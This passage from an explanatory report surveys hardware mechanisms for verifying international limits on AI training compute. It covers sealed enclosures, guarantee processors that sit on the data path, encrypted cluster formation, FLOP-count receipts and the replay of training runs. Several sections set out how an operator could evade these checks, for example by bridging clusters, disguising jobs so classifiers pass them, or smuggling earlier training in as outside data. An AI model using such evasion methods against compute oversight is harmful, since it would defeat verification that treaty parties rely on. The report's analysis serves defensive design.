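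Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody opens after sealing. This is possible if each enclosure contains spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. A rack with four spares for its 72 working chips could stay closed for three years only if, on average, fewer than 2 per cent of the chips failed permanently each year. That limit is about a tenth of Llama 3's interruption rate, and the calculation leaves out failed pumps, cables and network parts. Spares are also easier to use in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where the chips form a grid and one failure complicates the routes between the others.

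If technicians do have to open the enclosures, someone must stop them from disguising tampering as a repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest structured access protocols but leave their design to future work. If the enclosure uses seals, an inspector could perhaps attend the repair and apply a new seal afterwards. A tamper-responsive enclosure would also need an authorised way to switch off its sensors, which attackers would try to abuse.

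Sealing each chip separately limits how much an attacker can expose by opening one enclosure. A manufacturer could also seal the chips early in the supply chain, before anyone could divert them. An attacker would probably need specialised laboratory equipment to alter logic inside a chip-sized enclosure, and a larger enclosure around it would keep that equipment out. But all data leaving a sealed chip would travel through unprotected space, so it should be encrypted. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 already encrypts the links between its 72 GPUs.

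An attacker may also rearrange the sealed parts without opening them. O’Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centres. To counter this, they suggest pairing components so that each checks the identity of the others and does not work in an unapproved combination.

### Treating the whole data centre as the enclosure

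At the other extreme, the boundary could be the wall of the building. Technicians could then repair machines freely, as long as someone controlled what they brought in and took out. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposed combining attested hardware, access controls that outsiders can verify, and tamper-evident security cameras that third parties can view.

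Thiergart and colleagues specify such a building for protecting model weights. The secure area has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio emissions, and no windows except where safety codes require them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Even with these measures, the draft calls for shielded racks and for tamper protection around the compute cores and accelerator memory, where data is unencrypted during computation. It notes that the makers of current commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, with protection against the most advanced states, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technologies.

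Both designs assume that the operator wants to keep attackers out. In the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility. Under a treaty, that person would work for the party under inspection. The walls and doors might still be useful, but the other side would need its own way to verify who had gone in and what they had done there.

The network taps of Cankaya and colleagues depend on a building-sized boundary of this kind. Their design assumes that physical monitoring forces all traffic through the taps, and it leaves that monitoring to others. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. One unnoticed cable or transmitter could therefore defeat the scheme, whereas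 compromising one chip-sized enclosure would free only one accelerator.

### The record of existing enclosures

The best evidence that tamper-responsive enclosures can work comes from cryptographic modules, the devices that banks and governments use to store keys. The US standard FIPS 140 rates their security on four levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated at level 4, the highest, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor.

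This record is encouraging, but it is hard to apply to AI chips. The lack of a public break is weak evidence of what a state could do in secret. The manufacturers also publish few details of their defences, which makes attacks harder to plan. FlexHEG would lose whatever protection this secrecy provides, because its designers want rivals to be able to audit everything. Much of the research on hardware security also concerns low-power devices such as smart cards and microcontrollers, which produce less heat than AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note this focus on low-power devices and suggest adding requirements for high-performance hardware to the upper FIPS levels.

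Seals have been used for longer in arms control, but their record there is weaker. Petrie and Aarne say that experts can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would still be difficult to do this to a large share of the accelerators in a data centre without anyone noticing, especially if cameras and other barriers back up the seals. A weak seal may therefore be enough to verify a limit on large training runs, but not to protect a model that a thief could steal from one machine.

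At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. Its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to chips, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. This is the company's own description, and an independent attempt to break the enclosure would be much stronger evidence.

Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with tamper evidence that operators could add to existing data centres. They estimate that adapting known methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and produce something deployable within one to three years. The project would begin by studying how often technicians need access, and outside specialists would try to break the result. A tamper-responsive enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state might need a separate project, possibly run by governments with access to classified research.

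Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They find it difficult to estimate the resources needed to open each additional device, which matter most for treaty enforcement. Suppose a state has 100,000 sealed accelerators and 100 teams trying to open them. If a team needs a day for each chip, the job takes 1,000 days, by which time the accelerators are near the end of their three-year life. If it needs an hour, working around the clock, the job takes about six weeks. The success rate matters too, because with a working tamper response the state loses an accelerator with every failed attempt.

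## Placing the guarantee processor on the data path

A secure enclosure can keep the owner away from the hardware inside it, but data must still get in and out for the accelerator to be useful. Petrie and Aarne propose putting the guarantee processor on that path, an arrangement they call an interlock. All data and instructions going to the accelerator, and all results leaving it, must pass through the guarantee processor, which can therefore record or block them.

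Placing the guarantee processor on the data path is most useful for work spread over many chips. A single accelerator in a huge training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The scale of the run can be seen from which chips exchange results, and an interlock can record those exchanges directly. A processor off the data path would need another way to detect them, such as comparing logs of what each accelerator holds in memory.

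An interlock relies on the traffic to and from the accelerator, so it can treat the accelerator largely as a black box. But traffic alone doesn't show how much arithmetic the chip did between receiving data and returning it. To determine that, the guarantee processor needs further measurements, such as readings from the chip's performance counters.

The drawback is that an interlock slows the computation if it can't keep up with the link it sits on, whereas a power probe can lag without delaying anything. Petrie and Aarne would therefore leave most of the work of moving data to existing circuits. The guarantee processor would read from a buffer on the path and control the encryption hardware. In an easier version, it would only read the buffer.

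### Four positions, three data rates

An interlock could be a block of circuitry on the accelerator's die, a separate chiplet beside it, part of the HBM, or a separate component that relays network traffic, such as a NIC. The closer it is to the arithmetic, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne give these rates for Nvidia's H100:

| Connection | Data rate | What an interlock there could record |
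|---|---|---|
| HBM | About 3 TB/s | Weights and intermediate results moving to and from memory |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | Exchanges with neighbouring GPUs |
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 GB/s | Exchanges with the CPU and with other servers |

The memory connection carries more than 20 times as much data as PCIe. Space is also tightest there, because the layout around the die affects how long memory access takes.

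Traffic within a rack bypasses the NIC, which matters more under some rules than others. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a single Vera Rubin rack would need over a year to reach it, so a developer who wants to finish sooner has to connect many racks, and the traffic between them goes through the NICs. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a single rack could exceed it in under five days, and an interlock in the NIC would have little traffic to record.

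### Amazon's Nitro as a precedent

Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC mainly because it is a separate part, which a data centre can add to an unfamiliar accelerator or late in a design cycle. Their precedent is Nitro, the system Amazon uses to protect its cloud customers. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes cards that plug into a server over PCIe but run their own firmware on their own chips. The cards carry all traffic between the server and the outside network. They encrypt traffic between suitably equipped servers, according to Amazon "without performance impact", and hold the keys in memory that neither customers' code nor Amazon's operators can read. A companion chip keeps the server's main processors from starting until the primary card has checked their firmware, so Nitro can block use of the server as well as carry its data.

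Amazon has extended the approach to AI hardware. ITPro's *AWS customers will be able to build multi-trillion parameter LLMs* describes a plan for Amazon's network adapter to encrypt the data that Nvidia GB200 servers exchange during distributed training.

Nitro protects customers from one another and from Amazon's staff, but Amazon designs the cards and maintains their firmware, and under a treaty Amazon could be the party under inspection. According to an AWS presentation (2026), the security firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 and affirmed its security claims. A rival state would probably still want to have its own experts examine the design and to have a say over updates.

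Large cloud companies would have to give up some control. They already have their own protocols for configuring clusters and custom hardware for network management and encryption. Petrie and Aarne think the companies could replace these, but at a considerable cost. Amazon can now update its cards while customers' jobs are running. If the cards served as guarantee processors, Amazon would need other parties' approval to change the relevant firmware. Cloud companies also decide internally which servers may exchange data, and those decisions could require outside permission too.

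### Forming an encrypted cluster

Before a job starts, the interlocks need to establish which devices belong to it. Petrie and Aarne's protocol begins with a declaration because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a NIC or switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, not the whole cluster.

It combines two kinds of encryption. With public-key encryption, anyone can use a device's public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can read. This is too slow for bulk data. Symmetric encryption is much faster, but sender and recipient need the same secret key. The protocol uses the slow method to deliver keys for the fast one:

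1. The operator declares a graph of the job's network, listing which devices will send data to which, with a unique ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor extracts the IDs of the devices to which it has to send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. In the central version, it sends the list to an outside approval service, which returns the keys and a certificate, possibly with limits on bandwidth or time. In the decentralised version, it looks up the keys in a table stored on the device.
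4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to that recipient.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the hardware on their incoming paths and can then decrypt the sender's data.

A chip that the operator leaves off the graph gets no keys, so it cannot read the others' traffic.

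AI chips often send the same data to many others, so each sender saves work by using one session key for all its recipients. However, an attacker who compromises one recipient can then read everything the sender transmits to the group and forge messages in the sender's name. To make forgery harder, the sender could occasionally use its private key, which the recipients don't have, to sign a hash of its earlier transmissions. Switches that combine results from several chips in transit have to decrypt the data first, so they would need their own guarantee processors.

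The two versions place trust in different parties. In the decentralised version, whoever compiles the table decides which devices count as genuine. This would normally be the manufacturer. Nvidia already lets data centres without an internet connection check device attestation locally. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the production of flexHEG devices publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. They also expect a central service to reduce public-key encryption, which could be a burden in very large clusters. If 16,000 chips all sent data directly to one another, step 5 alone would take about 256 million encryptions.

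### What an approval service would learn

In the central version, every device must report its place in the cluster before work begins. Petrie and Aarne consider this a useful level of transparency between countries. The service would learn how many and which accelerators each job uses, and when the job starts. It would not receive the weights, code or training data. However, the pattern of connections might reveal how the developer divides a model among chips, which a competitor could find valuable.

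Requests to the service could also reveal how reliable the owner's machines are. If each interruption of Meta's Llama 3 training run had required a new graph, the service would have received a request about every 2.8 hours, and any delay in answering would have kept 16,000 chips idle.

The decentralised version avoids this disclosure, but a table of genuine devices doesn't limit how many of them can work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with, which only an authorised party can change. A cap on direct partners would not be enough, because chips in a ring of any length need only two neighbours each. The guarantee processors would have to count all the devices in the declared graph and confirm with one another that the operator had given them all the same graph.

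### Confining a job to a fixed set of chips

The RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a pod of chips that can communicate with each other at full speed but only very slowly with anything outside the pod. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, each chip is authorised in advance to connect only within its pod, and stops working if it detects an unauthorised change. They note that this makes broken chips hard to replace.

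Encryption is a more adaptable way to get a similar result. The approval service releases keys only for the approved chips, so any other chip that receives the data can't decrypt it. When a chip fails, the operator can submit a new graph with a spare in its place. O'Gara and colleagues observed in 2025 that the H100 had dedicated hardware for encrypting PCIe traffic but would probably need more to encrypt NVLink traffic. Nvidia has since added NVLink encryption, first for groups of up to eight GPUs and then for the 72 in a Vera Rubin rack. That removes one hardware obstacle, but an independent guarantee processor would still need control of the keys.

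Pods can also be built without cryptography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests wiring existing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with very low bandwidth between groups. Inspectors could check the wiring with cameras and special network equipment, without access to the computation.

Both kinds of pod are vulnerable to an owner who splits one training run between clusters that are supposed to be separate. In data parallelism, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the groups regularly average their gradients, the adjustments to the weights. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge and secretly pass the averages between clusters. A bridge might need only a handful of successful attacks, whereas an owner escaping a licence built into every chip would have to defeat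 the mechanism thousands of times. The owner could also send data through the CPU instead of over NVLink, though more slowly, so the interlocks have to cover every route out of the accelerator.

Better training methods would make fixed sets easier to bridge, because less data would have to pass between them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will become much less effective for this reason. Ansari rates restrictions built into the chips as speculative, but considers limits imposed through external network equipment achievable in the near term.

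### How much computing the encryption would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by comparing the operations it requires with the number an H100 can perform. They assume AES-GCM, a widely used method that both hides data and reveals changes to it. The encryption takes roughly 50 operations per byte, and authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit integers, so the share of its capacity is

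share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

For NVLink's 900 GB/s, this gives about 3.4 per cent. The memory connection would take 11 per cent and PCIe 0.5 per cent. (The printed calculation for PCIe uses the memory bandwidth by mistake, but its result is correct for 128 GB/s.)

If the cost of the system rises in proportion, only the PCIe figure fits within the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne would ordinarily tolerate. Rechecking a sample of the accelerator's calculations would add another 0.5 per cent, bringing the total to about 1 per cent. Encrypting NVLink would be acceptable where regulation required it, and encrypting all memory traffic would be acceptable only with high-level political backing. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might reduce the overhead.

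The estimate covers the amount of work but not the delay. AES-GCM helps reduce the delay because the hardware can prepare a stream of random-looking bits before the data arrives. Combining the bits with the data then takes almost no time, and the hardware can send the authentication code separately. Each message needs a number, called a nonce, that the sender never uses again with the same key. Reusing a nonce could let an attacker work out secret key material, so a guarantee processor that restarts must not resume an old session with its nonce counter reset.

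### Checking a random sample instead

An interlock that can't encrypt all its traffic could authenticate part of it. In Petrie and Aarne's lower-overhead scheme, the two devices first privately share a symmetric key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data the sender will authenticate, about one in *N*. The sender attaches a code to every block, but most of the codes are fake, and an outsider cannot tell which are real. The recipient checks a random selection of the real ones. The cryptographic work falls by a factor of *N*, so with *N* = 10, the 11 per cent for memory traffic would become about 1.1 per cent.

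Suppose *N* is 100 and the recipient checks half of the real codes. Each block then has a 1 in 200 chance of being checked. An attacker who alters one block will escape detection 99.5 per cent of the time, but one who alters 1,000 blocks will escape only 0.7 per cent of the time. The scheme is therefore much better at catching large-scale smuggling than a single decisive alteration. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important blocks, such as those that carry the running FLOP count.

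The attacker must not be able to learn which blocks are safe to alter. The cryptographic hardware would probably have to run constantly, because bursts of activity could reveal the real codes. The response to a discrepancy should also be partly random, so that the attacker can't sacrifice one device to test which changes go unnoticed.

Sampling doesn't hide the data, so it cannot confine a job to approved chips as firmly as encryption can. An unapproved chip could read the traffic, although it would risk detection whenever it sent results back. But sampling is easier to combine with existing security systems, so a cloud company might be able to keep its own encryption.

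### The missing performance test

The encryption estimate does not resolve Ansari's objection that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor reduces performance. A guarantee processor can have enough computing power and still delay the accelerator, for example if its buffer fills or it takes too long to release each message.

The closest measurement is of encryption built into the GPUs themselves. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) compares the speed of a large language model with confidential computing on and off, using an HGX B300 system. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent with it on, and the largest losses came with shorter prompts, although Nvidia advertises 98 per cent of normal performance. Nvidia attributes the slowdown to lower bandwidth between CPU and GPU and to the extra time needed to send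 each piece of work to the GPU securely.

These losses are encouragingly small, but the test involved inference on one system, with no separate processor inspecting the traffic. Training across many racks could be affected differently, since chips often need one another's results before they can continue. Developers try to overlap communication with calculation, so a short delay might not slow training, while a slightly longer one could leave thousands of chips idle.

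To settle the question, engineers would have to run the same training job on several racks with and without interlocks. They could start with a device that only forwards data, then add buffer reads, encryption and logging one at a time to find which one causes a slowdown. Petrie and Aarne want the eventual NIC to encrypt 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second, and suggest prototyping the logging and checking on a standard programmable NIC. They estimate that assessing existing processors would take 2 to 4 person-years and that designing an open-source guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40.

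## How a workload can be checked without being disclosed

An interlock lets the guarantee processor read the data that enters and leaves an accelerator. Turning that data into a signed statement that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP takes much more work, especially if nobody outside the building may see the data. Petrie and Aarne compare four approaches. A developer can keep logs for a later audit, let software classify the job from its pattern of activity, declare each operation so that the hardware can check it, or use a software framework that allows only checkable operations.

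### Memory snapshots for a later audit

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a detailed version of the first approach. At random times, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the model weights from its HBM to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, which it keeps on the chip or sends to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random, or the owner could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

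A large model is spread over many chips, so a snapshot contains only a shard of it, but even a shard has millions or billions of numbers. Two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same shard, so it can identify the run it came from. To show how the shard was produced, the developer keeps a training transcript: the data in the order it was used, the settings, and a series of complete copies of the weights, called checkpoints. At the audit, the developer provides the shard that matches the hash and a transcript of training that results in that shard.

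The verifier needs only one snapshot from a forbidden run, so inspectors can visit a random sample of chips. Shavit calculates that with ten million H100-class chips and a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 6,000 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run twice the limit within a month. If the limit were 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the size of GPT-3's training run, inspectors would need to examine about 2.4 million chips a year. The method is therefore practical only for very large runs.

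The simplest way to check a workload is to show the auditor everything, including the weights and the training data. To avoid this, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of the training transcript, and later loads the transcript itself into the cluster, where agreed programs check it and report whether it passed. Confidential computing might do the same job without a separate cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest two simpler arrangements. The developer could keep the logs on site and open them only after an incident, or regulators could get access to the logs after a delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable.

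Developers could keep most of their training code unchanged, but they would have to store checkpoints that may each take up terabytes. They would also need transcripts for small jobs, since a shard on its own doesn't show whether it came from a large run. The firmware would have to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Some jobs on the same chips, such as climate models, have no weights to record. Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until someone finds a reliable way to tell these jobs from training.

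Mistakes are most likely in the audit itself. Petrie and Aarne warn that skilled engineers might need a long time to spot a workload subtly designed to hide a violation. A developer might also invent a transcript that leads to the right shard, so the verifier has to test the transcript, usually by re-running parts of the training.

### Classifying unmodified workloads

The second approach doesn't require developers to change anything. Software on the guarantee processor classifies each job by its clock cycles, power use, memory use and communication. O'Gara and colleagues expect a large training run to stand out because it uses many accelerators, runs steadily near maximum throughput, and regularly exchanges data between chips. The verifier learns only the classification, for example that a job was inference.

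Classifiers have done well on ordinary workloads in tests, but they rely on resemblance to known examples and can both flag innocent jobs and miss prohibited ones. If the software flags an innocent job, the developer may have to reveal it to show that it was harmless, which is the disclosure the check was meant to avoid. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead construct a small example, with no secrets in it, that sets off the same false alarm.

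A developer who is breaking the rules can disguise a job by adding irrelevant computation or, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, by dividing it among several data centres. A developer who doesn't mind being discovered can keep altering the job until the classifier passes it. Disguising a job makes it less efficient, but the developer may accept that.

A covert adversary will find it harder to fool a classifier if it doesn't know how the classifier works. But keeping that secret from a state would be difficult, and some agreements will require the parties to publish their methods. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose storing the usage logs and running improved classifiers on them later, so that a cheat would have to fool software that doesn't exist yet. They also suggest having a language model read the kernels and logs on hardware inside the data centre, so that the developer can be confident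 that nothing leaks.

Because of these errors, classification seems better suited to selecting jobs for closer review than to stopping them automatically. Petrie and Aarne say researchers still need to assemble a set of permitted and forbidden workloads and have people try to defeat the classifiers.

### Declared compute graphs

In the third approach, the developer declares what the job does and the hardware checks the declaration. The declaration is a compute graph, a record of the operations and data transfers that produced a result. Each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, acts on blocks of data, and the graph shows where each block came from. A program can trace the finished weights back through the graph to the random numbers with which training began. Along the way, it can add up the operations or look for a required evaluation, and the verifier receives only the answer.

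A static declaration covers the whole job before it starts, so the guarantee processor can reject a forbidden job outright. This works when the operations are the same whatever the data, as in a fixed number of inference steps with a dense model, which uses all its weights every time. It doesn't work for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few experts, and nobody knows which ones until it has processed the token. Choosing 8 experts out of 128 allows about 1.4 trillion possible selections for one token in one layer.

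Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that the experts a token reaches in a mixture-of-experts model can also depend on other requests in the same batch, because each expert has limited capacity. According to Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, most leading models are mixture-of-experts models. A purely static scheme would therefore exclude most of the models that a treaty is likely to cover.

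With dynamic declaration, the machine reports each operation as it happens, including which experts the router chose. The guarantee processor logs the reports and periodically checks whether the job so far complies with the rules. Checking operations as they run also avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine everything about a program's behavior from its code alone. However, a forbidden job can run until the next check.

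Developers would need software to produce these declarations. Petrie and Aarne think developers could adapt existing tools such as PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models that already supports static graphs. The list of permitted operations could be fairly short because accelerators are specialised. Google's TPUs, for example, mainly perform operations on tensors (large blocks of numbers), ordinary arithmetic and a few other mathematical functions.

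The size of the log is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels a second and that each takes 1 KB to describe, giving 10 KB a second. One chip's log is easy to store, but 100,000 chips working on the same job would produce 1 GB a second, or 86 terabytes a day, and every guarantee processor would have to store all of it to keep its own copy of the graph. A million chips would produce 10 GB a second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. The processors therefore have to share the analysis or keep only a summary of what the rule requires.

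### Recomputing a random sample

The guarantee processor still has to check that the accelerator did what the developer declared. If the accelerator can be trusted to follow instructions, the processor can read the kernels as they arrive. Otherwise, it can recompute a random part of each result and compare it with the accelerator's output.

Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices produces 100 million numbers, each of which takes 10,000 multiplications. The processor can check 100 of these numbers with a million multiplications, a millionth of the original work, but it has to read the right inputs before the accelerator overwrites them. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, and that a result is difficult to check if it depends on data inside the accelerator that the processor can't read.

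The formula for sampling traffic records, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, applies here too, so 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an owner who falsifies 0.1 per cent of the results. The total number of results doesn't appear in the formula, so as long as it is much larger than 3,200, the verifier needs no more checks for a large data centre than for a small one. Detecting a smaller fraction with the same confidence takes proportionally more checks, such as 32,000 for 0.01 per cent.

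Like the interlock's spot checks on traffic, this method can easily miss a single decisive change. A developer who secretly replaced a model's weights in one step would almost certainly go undetected unless another test checked for sudden changes.

### Frameworks that allow only checkable operations

The fourth approach limits what developers can run on the hardware. All jobs must go through a software framework that has no commands for forbidden or uncheckable operations. The framework could also require developers to enter a model's size before creating it, which would make a limit on model size trivial to check. Or it could assign the accelerators itself so that no job gets more than its share. The verifier learns that the job went through the framework and, if the rule requires it, the values the developer entered.

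There should be few false alarms, because the framework prevents developers from writing forbidden jobs. The danger is that a flaw in the framework could allow one. Adapting PyTorch would be quicker than building a new framework, but Petrie and Aarne warn that it could contain vulnerabilities because its makers didn't design it for security.

This approach also demands the most from developers. A framework that accepted only static declarations would rule out mixture-of-experts models, and researchers who invented a new kind of operation might have to wait for the framework to support it. The framework would also have to work on several makes of accelerator. The approach may suit routine inference better than research, since a company serving a finished model repeats the same operations.

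### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne work out in detail how to guarantee a limit on the number of operations used to produce a set of weights. Under ordinary bookkeeping, a developer with their own data centre could falsely declare 80 per cent of the computing as inference and 20 per cent as training, while using the whole facility for a single training run. They could also present one long run as several unrelated short ones.

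The proposed method follows the data instead. Every result travels with what Petrie and colleagues call a receipt for the work that went into it. The method assumes that each interlock can count the operations of its own accelerator, for instance by reading performance counters or the kernels. It then works as follows:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
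2. Each interlock creates a new session ID for itself and sets the count for that ID to zero.
3. As the accelerator works, its interlock adds the operations to its own count.
4. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock first sends its entire log, which lists every session ID it knows and the count for each.
5. The receiving interlock adds any new IDs to its own log. If an ID is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

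The number of operations that could have contributed to a result is the sum of the counts in its accompanying log.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The last column shows what would happen if each chip kept only one running total and added each total it received.

| Event | A's log | B's log | Single running total |
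|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | A has 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 | B has 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000 |

The correct answer is 3,000. The running total reaches 5,000 because A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and cannot detect that B's figure already includes that 2,000. In real training, chips exchange results constantly, so the error would soon become enormous. If two chips kept swapping totals and adding them, the figure would double with every exchange.

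Keeping the higher count works because a session's count never goes down, so the higher figure is more recent and includes the lower. Suppose A had performed another 500 operations while it waited for B. A's own entry would be 2,500, while the log from B would still have 2,000 for A. A would keep 2,500, add B's 1,000 and get the correct total of 3,500.

Each entry in the log needs 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 bytes for the count and one bit for the type of source, so a million sources take up about 30 MB. Unlike the full compute graph, the log grows only when new sources appear, however long the job runs. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 MB insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another. It would be more of a burden on short, frequent messages, since even a Vera Rubin GPU, with 0.2 terabytes a second of network bandwidth, would take 0.15 milliseconds to send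 it. They suggest that intermediate nodes could combine the counts for groups of chips if necessary.

An accelerator may start sending a result before it has finished the computation. Operations performed after the log has gone out could then affect the rest of the message without being counted. To prevent this, the interlock adds an allowance to its own count in advance and stops the transmission if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. It also holds back incoming data until the transmission ends. The allowance makes the total slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up, because other chips keep the highest count instead of adding the counts.

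When a result leaves the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed certificate containing the full log. Anyone who combines two results can see which sources they share and count each shared source only once.

### Earlier work hidden in outside data

Every count of operations starts at zero after a restart, so a developer could evade the limit by training a model up to it, saving the weights, restarting the chips and loading the weights again as "training data". The second run would benefit from the first, but its count would leave out the first run's operations. Two clusters running at the same time could also disguise their exchanges as outside data.

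One remedy is to audit the data. The interlock hashes everything that enters and logs the hash and the amount of data. An auditor separately inspects the dataset, perhaps by tracing random samples to their sources to confirm that people produced them, and signs the dataset's hash. If the two hashes match, the data that entered is the data the auditor inspected.

Text generated by another AI model would fail that inspection, but if the model ran on monitored chips, the text could come with its own log, which would include the operations used to train that model. A small model trained on a large model's answers would therefore have the large model's entire operation count added to its own, which policymakers might or might not want.

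The other remedy is to enforce a delay. The auditor only confirms having seen the data's hash, say, three months earlier, without inspecting the data itself. An entry in a public blockchain could serve the same purpose. If each run stops at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer who wants to reach 10²⁷ needs ten runs with nine waits between them, which take at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and arrive at 30 months.) The delay would also burden honest developers, because they couldn't train on anything from the past three months without an audit.

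A much shorter delay might be enough to stop clusters from secretly working in parallel. Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds could slow them down considerably, and the interlock could impose that delay itself by holding outside data in a buffer. Training methods that need less frequent communication would make the delay less effective.

A chatbot's users can't wait for either remedy, so the interlock has to admit small amounts of unexplained data and track the total, which would grow quickly for a busy service. Cankaya cites a figure of about 2 × 10¹² tokens a day for OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, and nine-tenths of those tokens are in prompts. At roughly four bytes a token, the prompts would add up to a terabyte in about three and a half hours, enough to hide a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Any allowance for user data would probably have to be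 much stricter on chips that can also train.

### What a correct count leaves out

The hardware's count of operations may differ from the developer's even if no one cheats. Chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run that a developer reports as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A treaty would have to specify which count it limits.

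The method also counts everything a chip has done since its last restart. If a chip answers customers' questions for a month and then joins a training run without restarting, that month's work is added to the model's total. But the count can miss work that doesn't lead to a message. Suppose a developer uses ten chips to generate a useful chain of reasoning for training, and only one succeeds and sends its result. The other nine chips' work doesn't appear in the model's log, although the developer needed all ten attempts.

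A limit on FLOP also becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Shavit notes that a given capability then takes less compute, so the verifier has to look for smaller runs and inspect more chips. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. The parties could lower the limit, but it would then cover more developers, and a single rack might be able to exceed it without sending much traffic through the NICs.

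The count also does not show what a model learned. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the receipts could also record the amount of training data and hashes of that data, so that a developer could later prove which data they used. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to do this reliably when a model is spread across many GPUs and only some of them handle the input data.

### Re-running parts of a training run

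A verifier can also check a developer's declaration about a workload afterwards by repeating some of the work on other chips. This requires good records from the developer but little or no change to the accelerators.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original and still wouldn't verify it. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that running the same procedure from different random starting weights produces different but equally valid models. Even with the same starting weights, small hardware-level differences gradually make the runs diverge. Over a few steps from a known state, however, the results should agree except for tiny rounding errors.

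Shavit therefore builds on a method called proof of learning. The verifier picks a checkpoint *W*ᵢ and trains it for *k* steps on the recorded data. The result, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ, should be close to the developer's next checkpoint:

‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The tolerance ε has to be large enough to allow for ordinary rounding errors, so some deliberate deviations will also pass. The developer must not know in advance which stretches the verifier will choose. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer publishes a hash covering all the saved states before the auditors select the stretches to replay.

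A successful replay shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result, but not that the developer took them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several ways to exploit this gap. A developer can join pieces of different training runs so that only the joins are false. If a transcript has 1,000 stretches and one false join, replaying 30 of them has only a 3 per cent chance of finding it. A better defence is to run a test that needs little compute on every stretch, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights or whether the model has memorised its most recent data best.

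A developer could also choose the starting weights or the order of the data so that training leads to a result they already have. Verifiably random choices prevent this in ordinary training, but in much reinforcement learning the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order beforehand. Shavit identified this problem in 2023.

The training code itself might be fraudulent. It could copy ready-made weights out of the "dataset" instead of learning anything, and a replay would reproduce the copy perfectly. To rule this out, the RAND working paper suggests requiring all training code to have the form

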